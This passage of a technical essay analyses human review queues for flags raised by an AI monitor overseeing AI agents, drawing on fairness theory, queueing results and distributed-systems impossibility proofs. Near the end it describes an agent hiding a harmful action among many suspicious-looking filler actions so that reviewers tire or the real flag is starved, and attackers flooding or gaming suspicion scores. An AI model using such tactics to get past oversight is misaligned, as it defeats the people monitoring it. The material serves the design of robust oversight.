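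Oldest-first order also makes selection easier to check. Because it is a safety property, an auditor can find a breach in the log, which is impossible for strong fairness.

The rule can allow some exceptions for urgent flags. Suppose six flags are ahead of number 118 when it arrives, and the company lets at most 50 later flags overtake any given flag. At the start, the flags ahead of number 118 and the overtakings still allowed add up to 56. Each overtaking puts one more flag ahead and leaves one fewer overtaking allowed, so the total doesn't change. The total falls by one each time a reviewer takes a flag from ahead of number 118, so reviewers take at most 56 other flags before they reach number 118. With no limit on overtaking, an endless supply of urgent flags could keep reviewers from ever reaching it.

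Computer scientists once worried about how complex a strongly fair scheduler would have to be. Van Glabbeek and Höfner recount that David Park, in 1981, doubted whether any method could be much simpler than keeping the windows in a queue and sending each one to the back after serving it. Michael Fischer and Michael Paterson later proved that a strongly fair scheduler for n windows needs at least n! internal states, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, while a weakly fair scheduler needs only n. For ten windows that is 3,628,800 states against 10. Since 22 bits of memory can distinguish that many states, the memory requirement needn't stop a company from scheduling its reviewers fairly.

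### The dispute over whether fairness means anything

Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of computer science, thought promises of fairness were worthless. In *Position paper on "fairness"*, Dijkstra (1987) considers a small program that repeatedly chooses whether to print a 0 or a 1, and stops after printing a 1. If the choice is fair, the program prints some finite number of 0s, then a 1.

Dijkstra asks what happens if this behaviour is part of a contract between the programmer and whoever supplies the system that runs the program. The supplier can cheat by making the system print a one immediately, every time. A customer who complains about the missing zeros has no case, because the contract allows the system to print none. If the customer threatens to sue, the supplier can instead make the system print zeros forever. This does break the contract, but no experiment can ever show it, because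 the one could always come next.

Dijkstra calls an obligation void if nobody can detect a failure to meet it. He compares such an obligation to a promise to think about somebody at least three times a week. He contrasts this with a roulette wheel. Nobody can prove that a wheel is biased either, but a long series of spins can make bias very probable, and a customer could sue on that basis. Fairness in his sense has nothing to do with probability, so a supplier who failed to provide it would go free for lack of evidence. He concludes that fairness "can be ignored with impunity".

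He objected to putting fairness in a contract, not to using it in the design of abstract programs. He was willing to assume that a fair scheduler would eventually print the one, and he had worked on proof methods for such programs himself.

Schneider and Lamport replied to Dijkstra in *Another Position Paper on Fairness* (1988) that the same argument would make termination meaningless. However long a customer has waited for a program to finish, it might still finish in the next minute. Few programmers would conclude that they needn't care whether it does. Lamport had also written a parody that claimed to be an early draft of Dijkstra's paper, with "termination" in place of "fairness". He showed it only to a couple of friends because he was afraid Dijkstra would find it offensive. K. Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra also published a reply to Dijkstra in 1988.

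The comparison with termination shows that Dijkstra's test is too strict for deciding whether a requirement means anything. It is a weaker objection to his advice on contracts, since he could reply that a contract should also say how soon a program must finish. Lamport later wrote that he and Schneider had left out the real argument for fairness, which is that it helps people reason about concurrent systems. Dijkstra was willing to use fairness in abstract programs, which suggests that he would have partly agreed.

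Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what the customer can see. A customer who only runs the program and watches its output can't detect the supplier's second cheat. Reading the altered program would reveal that it has no instruction to print a one. A promise of fairness is empty if the customer can only observe results, but a customer who can inspect the selection rule may be able to refute the promise quickly.

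Van Glabbeek and Höfner instead object that fairness assumptions are often false. They write that assuming fairness essentially means assuming that anyone who tries something often enough will eventually succeed, and that nothing in physics supports this. In another of their examples, Bob keeps calling Alice, who could answer but can always do something else instead, such as eat an apple. The standard fairness assumptions imply that she eventually picks up, but in reality she may have decided never to speak to him again.

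Fairness assumptions are accepted in exceptional cases. The alternating bit protocol, for example, sends messages over an unreliable channel and resends each one until it is acknowledged. No such protocol could work if every attempt failed, so a proof has to assume that some attempts eventually succeed. Without that assumption, engineers couldn't check the rest of the protocol for mistakes.

### What a bare assertion of fairness is worth

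Suppose the example company says on its website that its review queue is fair and that no flag will be passed over forever, but doesn't say how reviewers choose flags.

Dijkstra would advise leaving the promise of an eventual response out of any contract. The company could break it without risk, so a customer gains nothing from having it in writing. "Reviewers take the oldest flag first" would be a better clause, because one log entry could prove a breach.

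A lottery would also avoid his objection, for the same reason as the roulette wheel. Suppose software picks the next flag at random and about 50 flags are always waiting. The chance that it passes over a particular flag 500 times in a row is 0.98 to the power of 500, or about 1 in 24,000. A log full of such flags would be strong evidence that the lottery was rigged, so an auditor could test the company's claim, although few people would want to choose serious flags by lot.

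For Schneider and Lamport, the company's sentence does mean something, and an auditor can use it as a premise. Together with the other four assumptions, it implies that every flag will be settled. To check whether it is true, the auditor still has to find out how reviewers choose which flag to take next. If they take the newest flag first, the company's claim has no basis. If they use their own judgment, the claim might be true, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

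Van Glabbeek and Höfner give a reason to start out sceptical of fairness assumptions. If reviewers pick whatever looks most important, a dull flag may appear on their screens a thousand times without anyone opening it, so repeated chances to open it don't justify assuming that someone eventually will. The company has a better case for assuming that a message the monitor keeps resending will reach the queue, because network failures don't usually block the same message forever.

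They also distinguish two uses of fairness that the company's sentence combines. In a specification, fairness is an instruction to the system's builders, who must choose a rule that achieves it. In a proof about a finished system, it is an assumption that the system already behaves fairly. If managers wrote "the queue is fair" as an instruction and nobody chose a rule, the auditor may later read it as a description of the queue.

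If software does the choosing, the company can often make a much more precise promise. *Finitary Fairness* describes a restricted kind of fairness that covers every fair scheduler with a finite number of internal states. Suppose the company's scheduler shares reviewers among a fixed set of categories and has 1,000 internal states. If it could pass over a category with waiting flags 1,000 times in a row, it would have to repeat a state. The same pattern of arrivals could then keep it in that loop forever, and the category would never be served, so the scheduler wouldn't be fair. A fair scheduler with 1,000 states must therefore serve every waiting category at least once in 1,000 choices. The company can put that number in its contract, and a log could show a violation.

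## Review capacity and the order of the queue

Whether a flag waits forever depends on how reviewers choose flags and how many they have to choose from. Suppose the example company has five reviewers who each settle 50 flags a day. Together they can settle 250 a day, more than the 200 that arrive. If four of them leave, the backlog grows by 150 flags a day.

The **load** on a review desk is the rate at which flags arrive divided by the rate at which reviewers can settle them. With five reviewers the load is 200/250, or 0.8, and with one it is 200/50, or 4. Suppose for now that reviewers work around the clock and their decisions take effect at once, so their time is the only limit.

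### Below full load

Queueing theory has a simple formula for a desk that works like a single fast reviewer. It assumes that flags arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The average time from a flag's arrival to its settlement is then

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates in flags per day. Multiplying this time by the arrival rate gives the average number of open flags, a rule known as Little's law.

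| Capacity per day | Load | Mean time to settle | Average number of open flags | Flags that take more than a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.80 | 29 minutes | 4 | practically none |
| 210 | 0.95 | 2.4 hours | 20 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 201 | 0.995 | 1 day | 200 | 37% |

The average time to handle a flag depends on spare review capacity, so small cuts in staffing can cause much longer delays. Cutting capacity from 250 to 210 flags a day makes the average flag take five times as long, and a further cut to 201 multiplies that time by ten.

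Five separate reviewers do slightly worse than one fast reviewer, because a single flag can occupy only one of them. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building oversight rules into agent systems, uses the standard formula for several reviewers. For the example company, the formula gives an average of 16 minutes before a reviewer takes a flag and 29 minutes for the review. *SARC* concludes that a company can't choose its rule for sending cases to people separately from its staffing. If the load reaches 1, the expected wait is infinite.

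The last column of the table applies when reviewers take the oldest flag first. The chance that a flag takes more than t days is then e^(−(capacity − arrivals) × t). With a capacity of 210, a flag takes more than a day about once every 110 days, and more than two days about once in 6,600 years. Every flag gets a decision with probability 1, but there is no maximum wait, because the chance of a longer one never reaches zero. If the monitor goes on raising flags forever, then whatever limit the company sets, some flag will eventually exceed it.

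Below full load, the order of service hardly affects whether every flag eventually gets a response. The reviewers repeatedly clear the queue, and each time they are all idle, they have settled every flag raised so far, regardless of order. For a single fast reviewer, the average time spent working between idle periods is also 1/(capacity − arrivals), which is one day even when capacity is 201 flags a day and arrivals are 200. A reviewer who takes the newest flag first could still never reach flag 118, but the probability of that is zero.

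The averages in the table are less robust than this conclusion, because flags from a faulty monitor update share a cause and arrive together. *Priority queues with bursty arrivals of incoming tasks* (Masuda, Kim and Kahng, 2008) compares phone calls reaching a cell station, which did arrive independently, with emails reaching one person's mailbox, which came in bursts of very uneven size. In the paper's model, the chance that n tasks arrive together falls as 1/n^γ. If γ is above 2 but no more than 3, the average queue length can be infinite even when the average arrival rate is well below capacity, because the rare bursts are so large.

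A few very long investigations can have a similar effect. Suppose the chance that a review lasts longer than x falls as 1/x^ν. *Waiting time asymptotics in the single server queue with service in random order* (Boxma, Foss and colleagues, 2012) shows that when a single reviewer picks flags at random, the chance of waiting longer than x falls more slowly, as 1/x^(ν−1). With ν = 1.5, the average review has a finite length, but the average wait is infinite. Every flag is still settled with probability 1, because the queue keeps emptying.

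With a load of exactly 1, random variation still empties the queue from time to time. *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, which models how people work through tasks such as answering letters, points out that no task waits longer than it takes the queue to empty. But the average time between empty moments is infinite, and so is the average wait.

### How a desk becomes overloaded

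A company with spare capacity may not keep it for long. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, studies patent offices, courts and journals that receive growing numbers of AI-written submissions. If the work grows by a fixed percentage each year while review capacity grows only by a fixed amount, the work exceeds capacity after a finite time. Without any hiring, that time in years is

ln(capacity / current work) / ln(1 + growth rate).

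If the example company's flags grow by 30% a year, its capacity of 250 will be enough for about ten months. Doubling the number of reviewers would add another 2.6 years. Naito's argument is about institutions that can't control how much the public sends them, whereas the company decides how many agents it runs. But it may not want to run fewer if customers are paying for more.

AI assistance for reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Queue & AI* (2026), a queueing model of teams that share work with AI, finds that AI can stabilise an overloaded workflow only if it reduces the total human time required, including time spent correcting errors. If 200 flags arrive each day, one reviewer working around the clock has 7.2 minutes for each. Suppose AI summaries cut a review from 29 minutes to 5, but one flag in ten later needs an extra hour of work because the summary was wrong.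 The average flag then takes 11 minutes, so the reviewer can settle about 131 a day instead of 50, but the backlog still grows.

### Four orders of service at a load of 4

Suppose four of the five reviewers have left and the last one settles 50 flags a day without AI help. The queue grows by 150 flags a day, so the order in which she reviews flags determines which ones get a response.

| Order of service | Flags she eventually settles | A flag raised on day 100 |
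|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | all | waits about 300 days |
| Newest first | about 25% | waits a few minutes or forever |
| Random | all, with probability 1 | has a median wait of about 700 days and an infinite mean |
| Highest suspicion score first | roughly the top 25% by score | waits forever if its score is too low |

The reviewer can take the oldest flags first. By day n the monitor has raised 200n flags. At 50 a day, she reaches the last of these on day 4n, so it has waited 3n days. A flag raised at the end of the first year waits three years. If the company retires its agents after two years, she needs six more years to finish the backlog. The company keeps its promise, but the waits grow without limit as long as the agents keep running.

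**Newest first.** Call p the probability that she ever takes a flag that has just arrived while she was busy. Flags arrive four times as fast as she finishes them, so the chance is 1/5 that she finishes her current flag before another arrives. In that case she takes the flag in question. With probability 4/5 a newer flag arrives first. She must then get through that newer flag, which happens with probability p, and after that the older flag is back in the position it had on arrival, so its chance is again p. Therefore

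p = 1/5 + (4/5)p².

The equation for p, the probability that the reviewer eventually takes a given flag, has two solutions, 1/4 and 1. She has time for only a quarter of the flags, so p must be 1/4, and the other 75% are never reviewed. The flags she does take have waited less than ten minutes on average.

**Random order.** The calculation has four steps.

1. On day t about 150t flags are waiting, and she picks 50 of them. A particular flag's chance of being among them is about 50/(150t), or 1/(3t).
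2. Combining these daily chances, the probability that a flag raised on day n is still open on day t is about (n/t)^(1/3).
3. This probability falls to zero as t grows, so she eventually takes the flag with probability 1. The same is true of every flag on the endless list together, because the failures form a numbered list of events that each have probability zero.
4. The probability is one half when t = 8n. A flag raised on day 100 therefore has an even chance of still being open on day 800, after a wait of 700 days.

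The average wait for a flag raised on day n is the sum, over all later days t, of the chance that the flag is still open. That chance, (n/t)^(1/3), falls so slowly that the sum grows without limit, so the average wait is infinite. Of the flags raised on day 100, about 30% are still open ten years later and about 10% after 270 years.

Whether the average wait is infinite depends on the size of the overload. In general, the exponent in step 2 is capacity/(arrivals − capacity). The average is finite only if this exponent is greater than 1, which means arrivals are less than twice capacity (a load below 2). With three reviewers and a capacity of 150, a flag raised on day 100 waits 50 days on average.

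### Random choice when the number of flags grows

If the daily number of flags keeps rising, reviewing them in random order can leave some unsettled forever. Suppose the number starts at 200 a day and doubles every year, while the one reviewer still settles 50 a day. By the end of the first year, the monitor has raised about 105,000 flags and she has settled about 18,000, so about 87,000 are waiting.

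A flag raised on the last day of that year has about an 11% chance of being selected in the second year, 4% in the third and less than 2% in the fourth. All the later years together add less than 2%, because the pool roughly doubles each year and she still picks the same number from it. The total is about 18%, so there is about an 82% chance that she never picks this flag.

Later flags are less likely ever to be taken, and one raised after ten years has about a 1 in 4,000 chance. The probability that she settles every flag can't be greater than the probability that she settles any particular one. Since that probability shrinks towards zero for later and later flags, the company breaks its promise with probability 1.

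The growth doesn't have to be exponential. If the daily number of flags rises by 200 each year, the backlog eventually grows with the square of time, so each flag's chances of selection still add up to a finite total, and it has a positive probability of waiting forever. A lottery that gives every waiting flag the same chance therefore fails strong fairness here, since a flag can be available at every draw and never be selected.

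Reviewing the oldest flags first still settles every flag, but the waits become impractically long. A flag raised at the end of the first year waits almost five years, and one raised at the end of the tenth year waits about 5,900 years.

### Priority and ageing

Most people would want reviewers to open a flag about a serious attack before working through thousands of trivial ones. The obvious way to do this is strict priority, where the reviewer always takes the waiting flag with the highest suspicion score.

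Suppose 200 flags arrive each day, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The password flag scores 60, so 80 flags a day outrank it. A reviewer who settles 50 a day cannot keep up with those, and once a backlog has built up, she never reaches the password flag. Flags scoring above x arrive at 200 × (1 − x/100) a day, which is less than 50 only if x is above 75, so 75 is the cut-off. Masuda and colleagues give the same cut-off in general form. On a scale from 0 to 1, tasks with priority below (arrivals − capacity)/arrivals wait forever. Tasks above the cut-off all get done, but those just above it can wait so long that the average wait is infinite.

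A low-scoring flag might still be reviewed while the queue is short. According to *Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics* (2010), if a person's tasks demand more time than the person has, a low-priority task has a positive probability of never being done. At a load of 4, if the lowest-scoring flag of all arrives when the reviewer is busy and nothing else is waiting, its chance of ever being taken is 1/4, by the same calculation as for newest-first order. With ten other flags already waiting, its chance is (1/4)^11, or about 1 in 4 million.

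The standard fix for starvation is **ageing**, which raises a flag's priority as it waits. Suppose each flag gains one point a day. A flag with a score of 100 that arrives more than 100 days after the password flag can't overtake it, because the password flag will already have gained more than 100 points. At most 100 days' worth of later flags, or 20,000, can get ahead of it, so a reviewer who keeps working will eventually reach it.

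But under constant overload, ageing gradually weakens priority far more than intended. After the first few months, a flag raised on day n waits about 3n + 200 days if it scores 0 and about 3n − 200 days if it scores 100. On day 1,000, that means 3,200 days for the least urgent flag and 2,800 for the most urgent. The company still answers every flag eventually, but it leaves even its worst emergencies for nearly eight years.

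A better rule for an overloaded desk divides the reviewer's time. Suppose she uses 40 of her 50 daily reviews for the highest-scoring flags and 10 for the oldest. The top 15% of flags, which make up 30 a day, still get quick attention. The oldest-first reviews eventually reach every other flag. The longest wait is about 15 times the number of the day the flag was raised, so a flag raised on day 100 waits at most about 1,500 days. That is a very long wait, but it is finite for every flag, and guaranteeing a response no longer delays the urgent ones.

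Software should raise a flag's priority the longer it waits, because people may do the opposite. *Time-Varying Priority Queuing Models for Human Dynamics* (2011) compares tasks whose priority rises with time and tasks whose priority falls. It suggests that researchers' updates to papers they have posted online lose priority as time passes. A reviewer choosing by instinct could easily give older flags lower priority in the same way.

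### Flags that expire

All of these results assume that a flag stays on the queue until somebody decides it. A queue with limited space can't guarantee that, even when reviewers can decide flags faster than they arrive on average. Suppose the company's software holds at most 50 open flags and discards any that arrive when it is full. If reviewers can decide 250 flags a day, the standard formula gives about one lost flag every five years. If they can decide only 210, the company loses nearly one a day. More space makes losses rarer, but if flags arrive at random forever, any fixed amount of space will eventually run out.

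In an overloaded system, a larger queue only delays the loss of flags. A queue with room for 10,000 flags fills up in 67 days at a load of 4. After that, the software discards 150 of each day's 200 flags, whichever order the reviewer follows.

Storing the flags needn't be a serious constraint, because each flag is a short entry and 150 extra entries a day take up little room. The company has good reasons to delete the trajectories after a while, because they are much bigger, it produces 40,000 of them a day, and they may contain customers' private data.

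Suppose the company deletes each log after 90 days. With one reviewer taking the oldest flags first, every flag raised after day 30 waits more than 90 days. By the time she opens the flag about the password, she can no longer see the agent's instructions or what it read from the database. She can dismiss the flag for lack of evidence, and the company can count it as settled. This technically keeps the promise of a response, even though no evidence supports her decision.

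It's worse if the rule deletes the flag along with the log. A reviewer who takes the oldest flags first then spends all her time on flags that are almost 90 days old, while 150 others expire each day. She settles no more flags than she would by taking the newest first, and does so three months later.

The same rule does almost no harm when there is even a little spare capacity. At 201 reviews a day, the chance that a flag waits 90 days is e^(−90), which is negligible. A company could therefore run for years without noticing that its deletion rule conflicts with its promise, and find out only after losing some reviewers.

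The remedy is to start the 90 days when a reviewer decides on the flag, and to keep the relevant part of the log until then. The requirement that nobody delete a flag or its evidence before the decision is a safety property, so an auditor can find a breach if the record of deletions is kept where the deletion rule doesn't apply.

### A maximum wait for capped arrivals

The formula 1/(capacity − arrivals) gives no maximum wait because random arrivals have no maximum. If something limits the number of flags, the wait has a hard limit too. This argument comes from network calculus, the mathematics engineers use to calculate the longest delays in computer networks.

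Suppose that in any period of t days, at most σ + rt flags arrive. Here r is the sustained daily rate and σ is the size of a burst allowed on top of it. Suppose also that whenever flags are waiting, reviewers settle at least R a day, that R is at least r, and that they take the oldest flag first. Then no flag waits longer than

σ / R days.

The proof looks back from the arrival of any flag.

1. Go back to the last moment when the queue was empty, and call the time since then t days.
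2. At most σ + rt flags have arrived since that moment, including the flag in question.
3. The reviewers have had work the whole time, so they have settled at least Rt flags.
4. At most σ + rt − Rt flags are left. Since R is at least r, that is no more than σ.
5. Later flags can't overtake, so the reviewers finish these σ flags, and the one in question with them, within σ/R days.

If the company allows 200 flags a day plus a burst of 500, and its reviewers settle at least 250 a day, the longest possible wait is two days. If they settle exactly 200 a day, it is two and a half days. Without the cap, flags arriving at random at an average of 200 a day would make the average wait infinite at that review rate.

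If reviewers settle 350 flags each weekday and none on weekends, they still average 250 a day, but the two idle days raise the limit from two days to four.

With the cap in place, other orders of service also have a maximum wait. If R is greater than r, the queue can't go longer than σ/(R − r) days without emptying, which is ten days in the example. Even a newest-first reviewer will have reached every flag by then. This limit is much longer than the two days for oldest-first order, but it still makes starvation impossible.

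The company can also work backwards from a deadline. If it promises a response within 48 hours, and allows 5 hours for the database owner to reply and 18 hours for the database team to act, 25 hours remain for the queue. At 250 reviews a day, the burst σ can be at most 260 flags.

This limit depends on a maximum for arrivals and a minimum for reviews, not on assumptions about probability as the averages do. A breach of either would be visible in a log. If sustained arrivals exceed R, however, there is no limit.

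### Who can enforce the cap

Limiting reviewers' hours doesn't limit the number of flags. Naito proves that, for the institutions in his study, such a limit keeps each review careful, but the backlog grows without bound if more work enters than those hours can cover. An institution that wants a bounded backlog has to control how much work it admits. If demand keeps growing by a fixed percentage and the hours stay fixed, the share it admits must shrink towards zero.

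The monitor could enforce the cap by discarding flags once it has used up the day's allowance. The reviewers would then meet their two-day limit for every flag they received, but the company would break its promise about the discarded flags, because the assumption that every flag is delivered would no longer hold. Raising the monitor's threshold instead would not break the promise, but the monitor would catch fewer problems.

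Holding excess flags in a separate queue doesn't help. If the software released 200 a day to the reviewers, their own queue would stay short, but the separate queue could grow without limit, and each flag's wait starts when the monitor raises it.

The remaining factor is the agents' activity, which generates the flags. The company can't guarantee in advance that only 0.5% of runs will trigger a flag, but it can adjust the number of runs based on the state of the queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and monitoring, among other things, the age of the queue. Above that load, the system must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Adding reviewers raises R, while the other two measures reduce the number of incoming flags and can be taken only by the company that runs the agents.

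Someone may also create flags on purpose. An outsider could send the customer-service agents thousands of messages designed to trip the monitor, or an agent could surround one harmful action with many harmless ones that look suspicious. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the second attack, in which filler actions tire the reviewer until she approves the harmful one. The filler also makes other flags wait, whether or not it affects her judgment.

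With five reviewers taking the oldest flag first, 10,000 junk flags in one day delay the next real flag by about 40 days. The spare capacity is 50 flags a day, so clearing the backlog takes about 200 days. Strict priority is more dangerous if the attacker can influence the scores. An attacker who produces more than 250 flags a day that outrank the password flag can keep it waiting for as long as the attack continues.

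Separate queues for separate sources can limit how much a flood of flags from one source delays the others. Suppose the company divides its agents into ten groups, gives each group its own queue, allows each group 20 flags a day plus a burst of 20, and has the reviewers take one flag from each queue in turn. Each group then gets at least 25 reviews a day whenever it has flags waiting. A group that stays within its allowance waits at most about 20 hours, even if another group raises a million flags.

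The separation works only if an attacker can't invent new sources. Naito requires verified identities because a submitter could otherwise multiply its allowance with false or borrowed accounts. The company assigns its agents' identities, so it can limit each group of agents reliably. Limits for each customer are weaker if anybody can quickly open many accounts.

Separate queues don't protect the flags inside the flooded group, and one of these may report the harmful action that the attacker wants to hide. If the group keeps raising more flags than its 25 reviews a day can cover, the waits in its queue grow without limit. The company can restore a maximum wait only by giving the group more reviewers or stopping the activity that produces the flags.

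## Monitors and messages that may be slow or dead

A reviewer can settle only the flags that reach her, and a flag reaches her only if the harness, the monitor and the queue software all work. Any of them can crash, and messages between them can arrive late or not at all. The delivery assumption is that every flag still reaches a reviewer. Whether a company can defend that assumption depends on what it will assume about timing.

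The **asynchronous model** is the most cautious option because it assumes nothing about timing. A message can take any length of time to arrive, a program can take any length of time over a single step, and clocks can drift apart without limit. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) gives a practical reason for using this model: workloads vary unexpectedly, so any limit on delays holds at best with some probability. AI monitors have such workloads, because one trajectory may record a two-minute customer query and the next a run of more than a day.

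Suppose a supervisor, a small program that watches the monitor, has received no messages from it since 16:20. The monitor may have crashed, or it may be partway through a very long trajectory, with its next message due to arrive at 18:00. Until then the supervisor has received the same messages in either case, so any rule it follows gives the same result. A rule that declares the monitor dead at 17:00 will do so even if the monitor is only slow. Waiting until 19:00 doesn't fix this, because the message could arrive at 20:00 instead, and a supervisor that waits forever never reports a real crash.

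### Reading the log a second time

The company can avoid much of this problem by making it harmless to do the same work twice. It can then start a replacement whenever it can't tell whether a monitor is slow or dead.

Suppose the agent's use of the administrator's password is entry 5,204 in the log. At 16:20 the monitor reads entries 5,201 to 5,210 and finds entry 5,204 suspicious, but it crashes before writing flag 118. A replacement monitor starts from the last saved place in the log, so whether it reads entry 5,204 again depends on when the first monitor saved its place. The design documentation for Apache Kafka, a widely used program for keeping such logs, compares two choices of when to save.

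- **At most once:** the monitor reads the entries, saves its place and then writes its flags. The replacement starts at entry 5,211, so no monitor ever looks at the password again.
- **At least once:** the monitor reads the entries, writes its flags and then saves its place. The replacement starts at entry 5,201, reads about the password again and can raise the flag.

At-least-once processing can produce duplicates. If the monitor crashes after writing flag 118 but before saving its place, the replacement raises the same flag again. The company can give each flag an ID built from its trajectory and entry number, so that the queue can detect the second copy. The aim is to make adding a flag idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The queue should also keep the first copy's creation time, because otherwise repeated crashes could keep moving flag 118 to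 the back of an oldest-first queue.

If a batch of entries leads to several flags, the monitor has to write all the flags before saving its place. Apache Pekko's *At-Least-Once Delivery* gives the same advice for any program that turns one incoming message into several outgoing ones.

The at-most-once monitor loses the password case without breaking the company's promise, since the promise covers only flags and the monitor never wrote one. To rule this out, the company needs a second promise of the same form:

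For each log entry j: `G(logged_j → F read_j)`

Rereading makes up for the crash only if the replacement monitor reaches the same verdict. An AI monitor may not, because it can give different answers to the same question. If the replacement misses the problem, the company is no worse off than if the original monitor had missed it.

The problem is worse if an entry causes the crash, perhaps because it is too long for the monitor to handle. Every replacement would start at entry 5,201 and crash at the same place, and no monitor would read the later entries. Queue software often limits the number of attempts for this reason. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers "dead-letter queues", which receive messages that have failed too many times. The example company could flag any entry that has crashed the monitor three times, send it to a reviewer and let the monitor move on.

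The log has to survive crashes too. Kafka keeps copies on several servers and treats an entry as committed once every up-to-date copy includes it. A committed entry survives as long as at least one of those servers does. If the connection fails before the harness receives confirmation, the entry may or may not be in the log, so the harness must send it again. Kafka's guarantee doesn't cover servers that behave maliciously, and it wouldn't protect the company from an agent with permission to alter the log.

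### Sending until somebody answers

The monitor still has to get flag 118 to the queue, which is impossible over a connection that loses every message. *On Quiescent Reliable Communication* (Aguilera, Chen and Toueg, 2000) therefore assumes a **fair link**. Such a link may lose any number of messages, but if a sender repeats a message forever, a working receiver gets it again and again.

The monitor can then send flag 118 once a minute until the queue confirms that it has stored the flag. If both programs keep running, a confirmation will eventually arrive. Otherwise, the monitor would send copies forever, and because the link to the queue is fair, the queue would keep receiving copies and confirming each one. The link back is also fair, so the monitor would eventually receive a confirmation.

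If the queue software has crashed for good, the monitor keeps sending forever. Aguilera and colleagues prove that no protocol in the asynchronous model can guarantee both delivery between two working programs and an eventual end to the sending. This holds even if the link loses only finitely many messages. To guarantee both, the sender would need a way to distinguish a dead program from a slow one.

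Their remedy is a **heartbeat**, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. The monitor counts the queue's heartbeats and sends another copy of the flag only when the count has gone up. If the queue has crashed, the count stops rising and the monitor stops sending, but if the queue is only slow, the count eventually rises and the monitor sends another copy. The monitor doesn't need to determine whether the queue has crashed, so it can't mistake a slow queue for a dead one. The count grows without limit, but a 64-bit counter would last more than 500 years even at one heartbeat per nanosecond.

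Commercial queues often delete messages after a set time, which can break a promise of eventual action. Amazon's queue service deletes messages after four days by default, and customers can extend that to at most 14 days, according to AWS's *Basic Amazon SQS architecture*. If the example company used this service with the default setting and closed its review desk for a five-day holiday, the service would delete the first day's flags before anyone reviewed them.

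A reviewer can also disappear after taking a flag. The usual solution is to make the reviewer's claim on the flag expire. In a Kafka preview feature, a program that takes a record has 30 seconds by default to deal with it before another program may take it. People need longer, so the example company might allow an hour. If the reviewer who took flag 118 disappears, the flag becomes available again when the hour ends.

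If she was only slow, two people end up working on the same flag. Even an unexpired claim doesn't always prevent this. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* warns that standard queues give no absolute guarantee against delivering a message twice during the claim period.

Expiring claims can also cause an endless wait. The decision on flag 118 took five hours, mostly because the database's owner was slow to reply. If the software rejected decisions made after a claim expired, it would pass the flag to a new reviewer every hour. Each reviewer would write to the owner, and none could ever record a decision. The software should accept late decisions or let reviewers renew their claims.

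With these precautions and a fair order of service, every flag gets at least one review, as long as stored flags survive, the links don't lose every copy, and at least one reviewer keeps working. This guarantee doesn't require detecting which silent machines are dead.

### Agreeing on a single owner

The company might want each flag to have exactly one owner, because two reviewers would duplicate work and might disagree about what to do. A single server could assign the owners, but assignments would stop if it crashed. Suppose the company instead uses three servers, which must agree on whether the day team or the night team owns flag 118.

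*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no method can guarantee such an agreement in the asynchronous model if even one server may crash. The proof assumes that the method makes no random choices. The result holds even if every message arrives exactly once and only one server has to eventually decide for the method to count as successful.

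The proof shows how unlucky timing can postpone the decision forever.

1. Each server starts with a preference for one team. Some starting preferences must leave the outcome open. Otherwise, changing the servers' preferences one at a time would at some point switch the outcome from the day team to the night team because of a single server. If that server crashed before sending anything, the other two would receive the same messages with either preference and would have to make the same choice, so its preference can't have fixed the outcome.
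2. While the outcome is open, take the message that has waited longest. There is always a way to deliver it, perhaps after some others, that leaves the outcome open. If there weren't, the outcome would at some point depend on which of two steps came first. Steps on different servers lead to the same situation in either order, so both steps would have to be on the same server. If that server then fell silent, the others would have to decide without knowing which step it had taken first.
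3. Repeat step 2 forever. Every message arrives and every server keeps working, but no server ever decides.

No server crashes in this endless run, but the servers still fail to agree because they have to allow for a crash. Fischer and colleagues conclude that every protocol of this kind has a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow or unreachable server can make all the others wait indefinitely.

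The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the run in its proof depends on an endless series of unlucky delays. Fischer and colleagues write that their result doesn't mean the problem is unsolvable in practice. They suggest making more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring only that a decision be reached with probability 1.

The company could also avoid the need for agreement by assigning odd-numbered flags to the day team and even-numbered ones to the night team. But if the night team stopped working, the servers would have to agree that it had stopped before they could safely reassign its flags.

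At-least-once review isn't affected, because it allows a flag to have several owners. The company still needs a rule for conflicting decisions. If the first decision counts, the servers have to agree on which came first. They don't need to agree if the stricter decision counts, because the result is the same in either order. If the stricter decision arrives after a dismissal has taken effect, the company can treat the case as reopened.

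### Delay limits that hold from some unknown time on

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, study systems that fall between the asynchronous model and a model where every delay has a known limit. In one version of **partial synchrony**, the limit always applies but is unknown. In the other, the limit is known but applies only after an unknown moment, which they call the global stabilization time. Before then, delays can be arbitrarily long.

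*Unifying Partial Synchrony* (Constantinescu, Ghinea and colleagues, 2024) proves that any property that doesn't refer to time and can be achieved with an unknown limit on message delay can also be achieved with a stabilization time. The version with a stabilization time is therefore at least as useful for most purposes. Designers can also assume that both the limit and the stabilization time are unknown. *Making Byzantine Consensus Live (Extended Version)* (2020) makes this assumption because nobody can accurately predict when a network problem will end or how fast the network will be afterwards.

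*The Computer System Trail* (2026) considers the assumption that a network misbehaves until some moment and then works properly forever a good model, even though it sounds unrealistic, because most networks have outages of limited length and then recover. Dwork and colleagues point out that the network needs to work properly only until the servers have reached their decision. For a pipeline that never finishes, it's enough that good periods keep coming and each lasts long enough for some flags to move forward.

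Under partial synchrony, the three servers can agree on an owner even if one of them crashes. Surviving two crashes takes five servers, because a majority must keep working. Dwork and colleagues' protocols never let working servers choose different owners, however long the delays, but they guarantee a decision only after stabilization. An outage can therefore delay the choice of an owner for flag 118, but it can't cause the working servers to choose two different owners.

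Chandra and Toueg describe the same idea from the supervisor's side. Their **failure detector** is a program that lists which other programs have crashed. It is allowed to make mistakes and correct them later. They judge its quality by two properties.

- **Completeness:** every program that crashes eventually goes on the list and stays there.
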